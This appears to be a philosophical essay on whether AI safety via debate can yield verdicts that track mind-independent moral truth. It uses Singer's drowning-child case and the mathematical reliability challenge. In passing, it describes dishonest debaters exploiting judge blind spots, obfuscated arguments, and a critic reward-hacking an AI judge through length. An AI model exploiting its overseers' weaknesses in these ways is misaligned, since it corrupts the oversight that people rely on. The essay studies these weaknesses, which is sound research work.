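# Why would AI debate verdicts track moral truth? The reliability challenge for moral realists

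## AI debate, moral realism and what it means for a verdict to be evidence

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot reliably answer by themselves. Two AI systems argue for answers to a question, a judge picks the winner, and the people training the systems treat the winner's answer as the better one. The method's inventors hoped it might eventually work for moral as well as factual questions.

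Moral realists think that moral questions have true answers that do not depend on anyone's opinion. Many of them also think that moral facts cause nothing. The judge's opinion decides who wins an AI debate, and if these realists are right, moral facts played no part in forming that opinion. It is then unclear why the winning answer to an ethical question should tend to be the true one.

### The debate game

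Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, start from a limit on training AI with human feedback. Some tasks a person can demonstrate. Others a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. Beyond these lie tasks where the person cannot even recognise a good result, because the flaw in a bad one is too subtle to spot. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might be flawed too, and so might the criticism of the criticism. Debate turns this regress into a game:

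1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, so each debater simply maximises its chance of winning.

The judge works from an instruction in ordinary language, for instance "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The verdict is the answer the judge favours at the end. The debaters learn by self-play, as the best Go programs did. After training, the system can stop after step 2 and give its answer without a debate. So verdicts matter mostly because they teach the system to say whatever judges reward.

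The running example in the 2018 paper is a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob counters that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A full case for either place would be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, too large to show anyone, so the debate follows a single path through it. Irving and his co-authors argue that if both players are strong, one path is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can learn something about which of two professionals plays better by watching one game between them.

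The path ends in a leaf judgement, a small question that the judge settles directly. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a shorter public account, describes disputes narrowing until they reach a claim simple enough to judge directly. In the paper, the narrowing stops when the other debater no longer expects to change the human's mind and resigns. The statement then counts as one the human can "correctly judge". This is a condition on how stable the judge's opinion is. On questions about passports, an opinion that remains stable after expert criticism will usually be true. It is much less obvious that the same holds for ethics.

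The proposal rests on the paper's central claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, there is some hope that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone). Irving and colleagues regard this as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others.

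Their theoretical support for it comes from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number. The judge cannot count them. But Alice must also state how many fall in the lower half of the range, and if the total is a lie, then the count for at least one half is a lie too. Bob says which half. Alice splits that half again, Bob points again, and eventually they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. In general, let H be a fast algorithm that plays the judge and outputs true or false. For a question q, a debate of two moves settles whether

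∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

that is, whether Alice has some move x such that H favours Alice whatever reply y Bob makes. More rounds add more alternations of "there is" and "for all". If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks single answers gets no further than the smaller class NP. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, and they concede that it treats judges as limited but free of error.

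"AI Safety via Debate" also reports one experiment. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one each declared a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. This is decent evidence for the paper's central claim in a case where the right answer is undisputed, since each image came with a correct label.

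The record since then is mixed. Theorists trying to design debates that provably work ran into the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a debater can easily produce a dishonest argument that the opponent has no easy way to refute. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes this problem as a major obstacle. The central claim is false where this happens, and newer protocols change the rules to try to restore it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied language models that learn from an AI judge's feedback. In preliminary runs without limits on the critic's turn, the critic soon dominated by writing at great length, because the judge favoured long answers. The paper also warns that debate may behave differently on value judgements, where the judge lacks "an objective truth anchor" and plausible talk is harder to tell from sound reasoning.

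Irving and colleagues worried about this from the start. When they had people play an informal version of the game about photographs of cats and dogs, lying proved extremely hard. But they noted that one could accept this and still doubt that debate works for complex moral questions, and asked "will humans be convincible away from initially wrong moral sentiments?" Their concern was belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already likes its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, Bob's best reply may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. They proposed choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers are prone to bias and measuring how the bias changes as debates grow from one step to two or three. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) has since tested whether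 debate moves judges towards the truth despite their prior beliefs, by measuring their accuracy before and after.

However, the phrase "wrong moral sentiments" presupposes a standard by which the judge's first opinion was wrong. A bias experiment needs such a standard, but in ethics it is controversial what that standard is, or whether there is one.

### Robust moral realism

One answer is robust moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks and can't be reduced to natural facts. Its best-known recent defence is David Enoch's book *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). Sepielli, in a review of the book, quotes its thesis as the existence of "objective, irreducibly normative truths". Some philosophers use "robust" to mean only that moral facts are objective.

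That first half is mind-independence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* explains with the example of a diamond. The diamond would still be carbon if everyone were convinced it was something else, but its price depends on what people think, so if we all thought it was worth more than $1000, it would be. Realists think moral facts are like the diamond's composition in this respect. Moral facts can still depend on minds in other ways, since whether an act was cruel depends on what someone intended and what someone else felt. Väyrynen's *The Supervenience Challenge to Non-Naturalism* puts the condition more carefully by saying that a moral claim is objectively true if it is true independently of anyone's attitudes or beliefs about whether it is true.

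The second half, irreducibility, means that moral facts are not identical to any facts that science could study. A utilitarian who thinks that being obligatory is the same property as producing the most happiness can be a realist, but not a robust realist in the sense used here. Robust realists think wrongness is a further property, of its own kind, that some acts have.

This leads easily to the claim that moral facts are causally inert, meaning that nothing happens, and no one believes anything, because of them. When bystanders shout at a man who is beating a dog, the blows, the yelps and the bystanders' upbringing explain the shouting. On this view, the wrongness of the beating, taken as an extra fact, does not help cause it. A thermometer's reading, by contrast, rises because the room is warm. Lutz, in *The Reliability Challenge in Moral Epistemology*, defines a natural fact as one with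 the power to explain our observations, so non-natural moral facts explain none by definition. Enoch's book likewise treats at least the basic normative truths as inert. This view is common among robust realists, but they need not accept it. In a separate paper, *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, Enoch is "rather agnostic" about whether moral facts have effects, and he names Graham Oddie as a realist who thinks they do.

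Even inert moral facts could vary only with ordinary facts, and nearly everyone in ethics thinks that they do. According to this thesis, called supervenience, two things cannot differ morally without also differing in some non-moral way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. A second act that was the same in every non-moral respect, including the sum, the method, the customers' trust, what the manager did with the money and every consequence, would also have to be wrong. The thesis usually covers all possible cases, so any wrong act has some non-moral features such that anything else with those features must be wrong too. Väyrynen thinks that robust realists have yet to explain convincingly why this should be so, if moral properties really are so unlike all others.

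Supervenience allows two debaters to argue about a moral question by arguing about ordinary features of the case, which do leave traces that a judge can examine. But the thesis doesn't specify which features matter.

### A test case: the drowning child

*Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer 1972) raises a question of this kind. Peter Singer wrote it in November 1971, when a cyclone and a civil war had made at least nine million people in East Bengal refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and all donors together had given about £65 million. Singer argues from the principle that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant compared with a death. The principle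 applies regardless of distance or how many other people could help, so it seems to cover a refugee ten thousand miles away as well. Giving to famine relief would then be a duty, though most people consider it generosity.

Alice and Bob debate whether letting a distant stranger die, when a small gift would save them, is as wrong as letting a child drown in front of you. Alice says yes and Bob says no. (A "yes" goes slightly beyond Singer's principle, which makes both failures wrong without ranking them, but it is the natural reading of the claim that distance makes no moral difference.) Bob might begin by saying that it is easier to judge what a person nearby needs. Alice can answer, as Singer does, that relief workers on the spot can direct the money almost as well. This is a factual dispute, and a judge could check it. Suppose Bob then says that millions of others could save the stranger,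 while you are alone at the pond. Alice asks whether you would be less obliged to pull the child out if other people were standing around the pond doing nothing. Singer finds that idea absurd. A judge who agrees is relying on a moral intuition, a moral judgement that seems true on its own, without being inferred from anything else. Here it is also the leaf judgement that the debate's outcome depends on.

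Singer admits that people do not ordinarily judge in the way the article recommends, but replies that this has no bearing on whether the conclusion is valid. A realist can give the same reply, but it is harder to do so while relying on a debate judge, because the judge is one of those people.

### Two readings of a verdict

Suppose the judge sides with Alice. On one reading, the verdict makes "yes" the right answer. Being right about a moral question would then consist in winning a suitably run debate about it, much as being worth $1000 consists in people being willing to pay that much. This reading fits the views that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls non-objectivism, on which moral facts exist but "thinking makes it so". The position is worth taking seriously, and it easily explains why verdicts would match moral truth, because a verdict that creates the right answer cannot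 be wrong. People could still disagree about how the debate should be run.

On the other reading, the answer was right or wrong before the debate began, and the verdict is evidence about which. Like a medical test, a verdict can be informative even though it can be wrong.

Realists need the second reading, on which a verdict is evidence of the moral truth. In a passage that Lutz quotes, Enoch writes that on a robustly realist view our normative judgements cannot be causally or constitutively responsible for the normative truths. This applies equally to the judgements of a debate judge, however many judges or rounds are added. If every judge on Earth sided with Bob, a realist would still have to allow that Alice could be right. The rest of the discussion therefore treats verdicts only as evidence.

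Irving and colleagues mostly describe a more modest goal, which is to bring AI behaviour into line with human values and preferences. Someone who wants only that can treat a verdict as evidence of what people value on reflection, whether or not it also matches a mind-independent moral truth. But a person who asks whether it *is* as wrong to let the stranger die, and takes the verdict as a reason to believe the answer, is relying on the verdict to track that truth.

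### Evidence as a ratio

A verdict is evidence for a moral claim if it is more probable given that the claim is true than given that it is false. The size of the effect depends on the ratio

P(verdict | claim true) / P(verdict | claim false).

The odds on the claim after the verdict equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. Take the claim that letting the stranger die is as wrong as letting the child drown, and suppose it starts at 50%:

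- If a "yes" verdict has probability 0.8 when the claim is true and 0.4 when it is false, the ratio is 2, and a "yes" raises the claim to about 67%.
- If a "yes" verdict has probability 0.8 either way, the ratio is 1, and the claim stays at 50%.

In the second case, the judge says "yes" 80% of the time when the claim is true, but also 80% of the time when it is false, so the verdict is no evidence either way. The likelihood ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, is 1. If it were below 1, a "yes" would count against the claim.

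Yeo's *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics* applies the same arithmetic to moral intuitions and compares them with medical tests. If 20% of patients have a disease, and a test comes out positive for 90% of those who have it and 30% of those who don't, a positive result raises the probability of disease from 0.2 to 0.43. An intuition that would occur with probability 0.9 if a moral claim were true and 0.1 if it were false raises the claim's probability from 0.5 to 0.9. Yeo picks these numbers for illustration. Doctors can measure how often a test detects a disease by giving it to people already known to have it, but nobody has an uncontested stock of moral claims already known to be true to test a judge on.

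The ratio is also hard to interpret for basic moral principles. Whether a small gift would save someone is contingent, meaning it could have been otherwise, but Väyrynen reports that philosophers widely hold basic moral principles to be metaphysically necessary. If it is true that distance by itself makes no moral difference, then it is true in every possible situation. In that case, if probability means chance or a frequency across possible cases, "the probability of this verdict, given that the claim is false" measures nothing, because there is no possible situation in which the claim is false.

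Yeo answers this by treating the probabilities as evidential, meaning that they express how confident it is rational to be, given our uncertainty about morality. We already reason this way about mathematics. A given forty-digit number is either necessarily prime or necessarily not, but someone who doesn't know which can sensibly put the probability that it is prime at 50%, run a program, and become much more confident of the answer. Debate judges and the people who read their verdicts can likewise be uncertain of necessary truths, because they are not perfect reasoners. This holds even if, as an objector might insist, a necessary truth follows from any evidence, so that a perfect reasoner would never be uncertain of one.

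We can then read the denominator as how confident we should be, supposing the claim is false, that judges would have favoured it anyway. For the forty-digit number, we can explain why that confidence should be low. If the number had been composite, the program would very probably have found a factor or the number would have failed a test, because the program's steps depend on the number's arithmetic. The reliability challenge is the demand that the realist give a similar explanation for the judge's intuitions about the drowning child, using moral facts that never had any causal effect on the judge.

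## How far a verdict depends on the judge

Debate can favour true answers only if the judge can somehow tell them from false ones. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) modelled mathematically what this takes. Their main positive result requires a judge who can verify every relevant fact. It is hard to see how a judge could do that for an ethical question.

### When a debate finds the truth

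The model has a set of worlds, or ways things might be. The actual world w is chosen at random, and both debaters see it, but the judge does not. A function τ measures how far each answer is from the truth in each world, with 0 for a correct answer. The judge can also run some experiments. Running experiment e in world w shows the judge that the actual world is in a particular set, e(w). For example, if the worlds are images, an experiment might reveal one pixel, and e(w) would contain every image with the same value as w at that pixel.

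The debaters pick their answers at the same time and then take turns arguing. At the end the judge runs one experiment, which can depend on what the debaters said, and the arguments and the experiment's result determine the debaters' rewards. The answer that earns the higher reward is the outcome, and its distance τ from the truth is the debate's error. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if the error is zero in every world and at every Nash equilibrium, and ε-truth-promoting if it never exceeds ε. The rule that sets the rewards does not include τ, so a debate can be truth-promoting only because of what the judge responds to.

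Kovařík and Carey could only prove results about a simpler case, which they call feature debate. In it, a world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and a debater argues by revealing one of them. Each debater gets N turns. The judge starts from the correct probabilities, updates them correctly, and rewards the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief. Kovařík and Carey assume that debaters never lie about a feature, because the opponent would point out the lie and the judge could check.

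A feature debate is truth-promoting whenever the answer depends on at most N features, because either debater alone can reveal all of them in its N turns. The judge then believes the right answer, so a false answer can't win against an opponent who can reveal them.

With N + 1 relevant features, the error can be as large as the scale allows. If a claim requires N + 1 conditions, each of which the judge initially thought extremely unlikely, an honest debater can establish N of them and the judge will still reject the claim. The dishonest debater only has to talk about something else. If the answer instead depends on whether an odd number of features equal 1, a judge who thinks 0 and 1 equally likely for each feature stays at 50% until learning the last one.

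Now take Alice and Bob's dispute about the drowning child and the distant stranger. As a simplification, suppose that Alice's "yes" (letting the stranger die is as wrong as letting the child drown) is correct exactly when four things are true:

1. The gift would reach the stranger in time to save them.
2. The stranger will die without it.
3. The gift costs the giver no more than wading into the pond costs the rescuer.
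4. Distance makes no moral difference in itself.

Give each debater four turns, and the theorem guarantees that the right answer wins, provided the judge can verify all four.

### The experiment in ethics

A judge can check the claims about the gift, the stranger's prospects and the cost much as a judge can check a pixel. The judge can look at a relief agency's delivery records, at death rates among refugees who got no aid, and at the price of a pair of trousers. These checks can go wrong, but it is clear what is being checked.

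It is less clear how a judge could verify that distance makes no moral difference in itself. If moral facts are causally inert, no instrument can detect them. The judge could ask a moral philosopher, but would then be relying on the philosopher's intuition and on a further judgement about whom to trust. Alice could derive the claim from Singer's principle, but then the judge has to decide whether to accept the principle. Such derivations must end at moral claims that do not rest on other moral claims. At that point the judge can do as Singer's readers do with the pond and imagine two cases that differ only in the feature at issue, but must rely on their own intuition about whether the cases differ morally.

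In the model, looking at a pixel rules out every image in which that pixel has another value. Similarly, consulting an intuition rules out every world in which this judge would have had a different intuition. The worlds here have to include ways things might be for all we know, since basic moral principles are necessary if true, and Kovařík and Carey allow any set of worlds. In some of the remaining worlds, distance may matter morally and the judge may fail to notice. The experiment reveals a fact about the judge, and how much it reveals about distance depends on how closely the judge's intuitions correlate with whether distance matters.

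So the theorem does not cover the drowning child. A moral feature that no experiment reaches is like one that the debaters never have time to raise, except that adding rounds doesn't help. Irving and colleagues give the extreme case of a coin the judge never sees, where debating heads or tails is useless. The judge must rely on the beliefs they started with. Kovařík and Carey list judges with the wrong starting probabilities among the obstacles to realistic debates, and leave open how gracefully debate would fail with such a judge.

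### A limit on what the verdict can carry

We can make the judge's role more precise. The following limit does not appear in Kovařík and Carey's paper, but it follows from their model with one extra assumption. Let

- M be the moral truth at issue, here whether distance matters in itself,
- N be the non-moral facts of the case,
- J be the judge's dispositions, meaning how this judge would respond to every possible series of arguments, and
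- V be the verdict.

N excludes facts about the judge's psychology, since those belong to J. Someone can know N and still be unsure of M, because knowing that M supervenes on N isn't enough to know which features matter morally. The probabilities are therefore evidential here too.

The assumption is that the verdict depends on M only through J. In other words, if we already knew the non-moral facts and the judge's dispositions, learning the moral truth would not change the probability of any verdict:

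P(V | J, N, M) = P(V | J, N).

The mutual information I(M;V | N) measures, in bits, how much learning V reduces uncertainty about M for someone who already knows N. It is never negative, and it is zero when V is no help at all. There are two ways to add up what J and V together reveal about M. One can start with J and add whatever V contributes on top, or start with V and add whatever J contributes on top. The totals must agree:

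I(M;J | N) + I(M;V | J, N) = I(M;V | N) + I(M;J | V, N).

By the assumption, V contributes nothing to someone who knows J, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative. Hence

I(M;V | N) ≤ I(M;J | N).

Given the non-moral facts, the verdict carries no more information about the moral truth than the judge's dispositions do. This is a case of the data processing inequality from information theory. If the dispositions carry no such information, neither does the verdict, no matter how long the debate is or how clever the debaters are.

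J includes the judge's dispositions to react to arguments, as well as the judge's first opinion. Suppose the judge begins by thinking that distance matters, and Alice then describes someone who can press a button to lower a rope to a child drowning in another country. The judge finds that walking away from the button seems just as bad as walking away from the pond, and switches sides. The disposition to react that way was part of J from the start. A verdict can therefore be far more accurate than the judge's unaided answer and still stay within the limit, because the debaters have found and used the more informative parts of J. The same is true of a panel of judges if J stands for the dispositions of all its members.

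In a related result from complexity theory, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, study debates about an input made of bits. They note that if the correct answer depends on every bit, the judge's decision rule must too. One of their proofs considers two inputs that differ in a single bit and have opposite correct answers. One debater argues exactly as an honest debater would about the first input, and the other argues exactly as an honest debater would about the second. The resulting transcript is a legitimate debate about either input, so a judge who doesn't read the bit that differs will give the same verdict both times and be wrong once.

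If Alice and Bob's disagreement depends on whether distance matters morally in itself, their debate can be word for word the same whichever of them is right. Human judges cannot observe whether distance matters in itself. They can only consult an intuition about it, which may or may not be correct.

### Debaters who know more than the judge

The assumption behind the limit might be false. In the model, after all, the debaters see the whole world, moral features included. Even if real debaters see less (Kovařík and Carey suggest this as an extension), a very capable AI system might have better moral knowledge than any human judge. If D is the debaters' own moral information, and it influences what they say, then the most we can prove is

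I(M;V | N) ≤ I(M;J, D | N),

which is a weaker limit. This is no mere technicality, because debate is *supposed* to pass information from the debaters to the judge. In the digit experiment, the judge knew nothing about an image until the debaters revealed some of it.

Debaters have no incentive to use moral information unless it helps them win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines a game in which, as in the original one, a debater's payoff is just its probability of winning. Suppose that distance does matter in itself, that Alice somehow knows this, and that the judge is firmly disposed to think it doesn't. If Alice honestly answers "no", she loses to a Bob who answers "yes". Over many rounds of training, debaters learn to say "yes". If the judge had been disposed to think that distance matters, they would have learned to say "no",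 whether or not it does.

Pixels are different because a debater can reveal a white pixel only if the image has one there. The content of the image therefore affects which moves are available, and so who wins. Whether distance matters morally doesn't affect the available moves. Alice can describe the button and the rope either way, and the judge will react the same way. With N and J held fixed, the debaters are playing exactly the same game whether or not distance matters.

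Only the true side can have a sound argument, meaning a valid one with true premises. But the judge rewards arguments that seem sound, and when a premise is a basic moral claim, whether it seems true to the judge again depends on J. If the judge is good at recognising true moral premises, then J already carries a lot of information about M, and the original limit allows the verdict to carry it too.

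There does seem to be one way for a verdict to contain moral information that the judge never had. Where two answers would do equally well with the judge, a debater loses nothing by giving the true one, and a debater that happened to be honest might do so. Imperfectly trained debaters might also tell the truth in some cases where it makes them less likely to win. But anyone relying on this is trusting the debaters' honesty, which debate was meant to make unnecessary.

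In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the debaters access to human judgement, which they explain means in practice that the debaters use what they learned in training to predict how a human would answer. On this picture, a debater's moral expertise is mostly expertise about people like the judge. An AI system could perhaps reach moral truths by some method of its own, but if moral facts cause nothing, the realist would also have to explain why that method is reliable.

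### What debate can correct

The limit holds for people who already know the non-moral facts, and hardly anyone does. Much moral disagreement depends on what would happen if people acted a certain way, who would get hurt, and what someone knew at the time. Alice and Bob can give the judge evidence on these matters, and a better-informed judge will usually give a better moral verdict.

Debate can also expose inconsistency. Following Irving and colleagues, Kovařík and Carey think debaters should be able to make high-level claims that then bind them, as when one says that a brown patch in a photograph is a dog's ear and the other says it is the collar of a white cat. A debater loses if it contradicts its answer or an earlier claim, or if it says something specific enough for the judge to check and find false. Suppose Bob claims that other possible donors excuse us from giving, but agrees with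 Singer that idle bystanders at the pond don't excuse us from helping. Alice can ask for a relevant difference between the cases. If Bob has none, at least one of his claims is false, and a judge needs no moral insight to see this. But the inconsistency doesn't show which claim to give up. Singer's readers can consistently keep the judgement about the pond and start giving, or keep their ordinary view of charity and decide that the pond case is less clear than it looked.

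Bad inference is perhaps the easiest error to catch. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who knows no category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, but must decide whether a certain "free functor" is unique. The debaters agree that it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. The judge can see that the conclusion follows without understanding any of these terms. Similarly, someone with no moral opinions could check that Singer's conclusion follows from his premises.

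The four claims about the drowning child give an idea of how much all this is worth. Treat each of them as a leaf judgement. Suppose that an unaided judge gets each of the three non-moral ones right with probability 0.8, and that debate raises this to 0.98. Let q be the probability that the judge is right about distance, which we suppose debate leaves unchanged, and let the errors be independent. The chance that all four judgements are right is then

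0.8³ × q ≈ 0.51q without debate, and 0.98³ × q ≈ 0.94q with it.

This is a large improvement, but the total can never exceed q:

| Accuracy on distance (q) | All four right, without debate | All four right, with debate | Likelihood ratio of a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26% | 47% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 36% | 66% | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 46% | 85% | 9 |

The last column shows how strongly a "yes" supports the view that distance is irrelevant, assuming that the three non-moral claims are true and that the judge says "yes" only after accepting all four claims. If the judge is equally accurate whether or not distance is irrelevant, the likelihood ratio with debate is 0.94q / 0.94(1 − q). The 0.94 cancels, as the 0.51 does without debate, so the ratio is q/(1 − q) in both cases. Better factual judgement therefore makes a correct "yes" more common but doesn't make a "yes" stronger evidence about distance.

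Debate makes a "no" stronger evidence that distance matters, because without debate the judge often says "no" after a factual mistake. Suppose the judge's intuition about distance is right 90% of the time (q = 0.9) and the starting probability that distance is irrelevant is 50%. A "no" then lowers that probability to 36% without debate and to 14% with it. Debate raises the verdict's information about distance from about 0.18 bits to 0.46, and the judge's intuition limits it to 0.53. When q = 0.5, the limit is zero, and the verdict gives no information about distance with or without debate.

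The jump from 0.8 to 0.98 is made up, and it may overstate how much debate helps, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) reported no known public test with human judges in which an oversight protocol beat letting the judges consult a modern frontier model.

### What the PSPACE result assumes about the judge

Because debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, a weak judge may seem to be enough for almost anything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues sharpened the PSPACE result in 2026 by proving that for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only a tiny part of the record, about 20 bits for a million-bit input. One debater writes out the whole computation, the other points to a single step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks that step.

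But the order of the words in the original theorem matters. For any problem in PSPACE, "we can choose a polynomial time judge" such that optimal play solves the problem. The theorem lets us pick a judge to suit the problem, one who gets every final check right. With a human judge we have to take the dispositions we find. (It also gives the debaters unlimited computing power, an assumption that *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes as too strong.)

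A single mistake by the judge can decide a debate, because the debaters can go straight to it. Suppose Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are below 100. The right answer is 25, but the judge tests every number correctly except 91, which looks prime but is 7 × 13. If Alice says 25, Bob keeps pointing to the half of the range that contains 91, until only 91 is left. Alice says it is not prime, the judge disagrees, and Alice loses. If she says 26 and counts 91 as a prime all the way down, she cannot lose. Optimal play still gives a definite answer, but it is the number of numbers below 100 that this judge would call prime.

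Later theory treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that the debaters and the judge's algorithm can query. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in the 2023 paper, motivate this with the drafting of laws and contracts, where "correctness is defined by human judgement". They also give the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning. One debater puts the probability that human raters would find a clear flaw in some study at 3/4. If the other debater challenges this, the question goes to actual raters, and the first debater wins if close to three quarters of them find such a flaw. The first debater therefore has to predict the raters' judgement correctly, and the study's actual quality matters only insofar as it affects that judgement.

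*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* has since given a protocol under which honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning the best policy whatever the opponent does. But correctness is again relative to the oracle. That may be enough for a contract. A realist who asks whether distance matters morally wants more, because a procedure that perfectly identifies what the oracle implies could still deliver a false moral claim. The 2023 paper acknowledges that the oracle is likely to contain errors in practice, and it leaves open what debate can verify if some of the oracle's answers are wrong.

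Irving and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from the PSPACE result. They suggest that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do. The question is then whether humans are above that threshold. This seems reasonable for arithmetic and logic, where someone who can reliably check single steps can check long proofs with help. But it is hard to see why the same threshold should guarantee anything about basic moral claims, because skill at checking steps doesn't help a judge tell whether a premise is true when none of the steps support it.

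### Where the lies succeeded

The digit experiment shows how debaters deal with a judge's weaknesses. Irving and colleagues trained the judge on randomly chosen nonzero pixels before the debates and kept it fixed during them. For each image they tried all nine possible lies and counted the liar as the winner if any of them worked. The honest side still won most of the time under these fairly demanding conditions.

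The honest debater won much more often when the liar had to declare a digit before the first move. When the liar could instead win through any wrong guess by the judge, the honest debater's win rate fell from 88.9% to 74.4% with six pixels and from 85.2% to 59.7% with four. This supports the idea that holding debaters to their claims makes lying harder.

The remaining errors are more interesting for ethics. When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were scattered over many pairs of digits. In the debates, successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, and the judge was particularly easy to convince that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues think the rules probably caused this. The digits were white on black, and the debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels, which are the ones that aren't fully black. The natural way to prove that a digit is not an 8 is to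 show black pixels where an 8 would have white ones, but the rules didn't allow this. In Kovařík and Carey's terms, the judge could not verify a relevant feature.

Debate therefore removed most of the judge's errors and left the rest concentrated where the judge was weak and the honest side had no reply. Overall accuracy does not show this pattern. A judge with a mistaken moral intuition might be just as accurate on average, since most disputes would depend on facts and logic, and still be wrong on nearly every question that depended on that intuition. Some proposed protocols tolerate errors on a small share of questions, but *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* warns that trained debaters might steer towards those questions.

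## The reliability challenge, from mathematics to ethics

A verdict can carry no more information about moral truth than the judge's dispositions do, unless the debaters supply moral information of their own. A realist who relies on verdicts therefore has to explain why anyone's moral dispositions would match facts that never affected them. Philosophers of mathematics have worked on a very similar problem since the 1970s, because numbers don't seem to cause anything either.

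### Benacerraf's two demands

Benacerraf (1973), in *Mathematical Truth*, made two demands on any account of mathematics. It should explain the truth of mathematical statements in the same way as the truth of other statements, and it should make sense of how people know some of them. Benacerraf compared two sentences:

- There are at least three large cities older than New York.
- There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17.

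(A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 28 = 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14.) The sentences seem to have the same form. The one about cities is true if three large cities stand in a certain relation to New York, so the one about numbers should be true if three perfect numbers stand in a certain relation to 17. This suggests that numbers exist, although they have no location and nobody has encountered one. Philosophers call this view platonism.

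Benacerraf also favoured a causal account of knowledge. If Hermione knows that the black thing in her hand is a truffle, the fact that it is a truffle normally helps cause her belief, perhaps through its smell. No such causal link connects anyone to the number 28. So the most natural account of mathematical truth seems to make mathematical knowledge impossible.

We could change the account of truth instead, and say that a mathematical statement is true when it follows from certain axioms, the statements from which proofs start. Mathematical knowledge is then easy to explain, because people can read proofs and check them. But Benacerraf replied that we would still have to explain why following from those axioms amounts to being *true*, and that just calling the right sentences "true" doesn't explain it.

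There is a similar choice in ethics. If verdicts create moral truths, those truths are easy to know, but it is unclear why persuading a judge should amount to being right. If "wrong" instead describes acts in the way that "old" describes cities, it is hard to see how anyone finds out which acts are wrong.

The logician Kurt Gödel thought we have something like perception of mathematical objects, since the axioms "force themselves upon us as being true". Benacerraf thought the comparison with perception had little content until someone explained how the axioms do this. A debate judge may likewise find it obvious that distance makes no moral difference in itself, but the realist still needs to explain how the judge's finding this obvious is linked to its being true.

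The causal account of knowledge was the weak point of Benacerraf's argument. Clarke-Doane (2016) points out in *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?* that Alvin Goldman originally proposed the causal theory only for empirical knowledge, and that nearly everyone, including Goldman, has since given it up. A platonist could deny that knowledge of numbers requires causal contact with them.

### Field's version

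Hartry Field's *Realism, Mathematics, and Modality* (1989) closes this way out by assuming nothing about what knowledge is. Field starts from a pattern that platonists themselves believe in. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Benacerraf Problem of Mathematical Truth and Knowledge* sets it out, for nearly every mathematical sentence p,

if most mathematicians accept p, then p.

This can hardly be a coincidence. Part of the explanation is easy, since mathematicians accept most theorems because they have proofs of them. What remains is a pattern about the starting points:

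if most mathematicians accept p as an axiom, then p.

Field also thinks we can explain why the accepted axioms are consistent. When mathematicians found that some combination of axioms led to a contradiction, they revised it. But consistency is not enough for truth, because two sets of axioms can each be consistent and still contradict each other. Field argues that platonists cannot explain, even in principle, why mathematicians accept true axioms rather than merely consistent ones, and that this undermines belief in mathematical objects, whatever reasons people had for it.

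Clarke-Doane notes that this demand doesn't require anyone to have the explanation already. People were justified in trusting their eyes long before they knew how eyes work, though they might not have been if such an explanation had seemed impossible in principle. The explanation also doesn't have to convince a sceptic. Field grants, for the sake of argument, that our mathematical beliefs are true and initially justified. We explain the reliability of sight with optics and evolutionary biology, which rest on things people have seen. That explanation wouldn't reassure someone who suspects that we are all dreaming, but it does show how our eyes fit the world around us. Field wants a similar explanation for mathematics.

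One unsatisfying reply, which the philosopher Øystein Linnebo calls "the Boring Explanation", is that students learn true axioms from their teachers and reason correctly from those axioms. We could say the same of a judge who was brought up with true moral beliefs. In both cases we would still have to explain how the teachers came to have true beliefs.

### The same question about a judge

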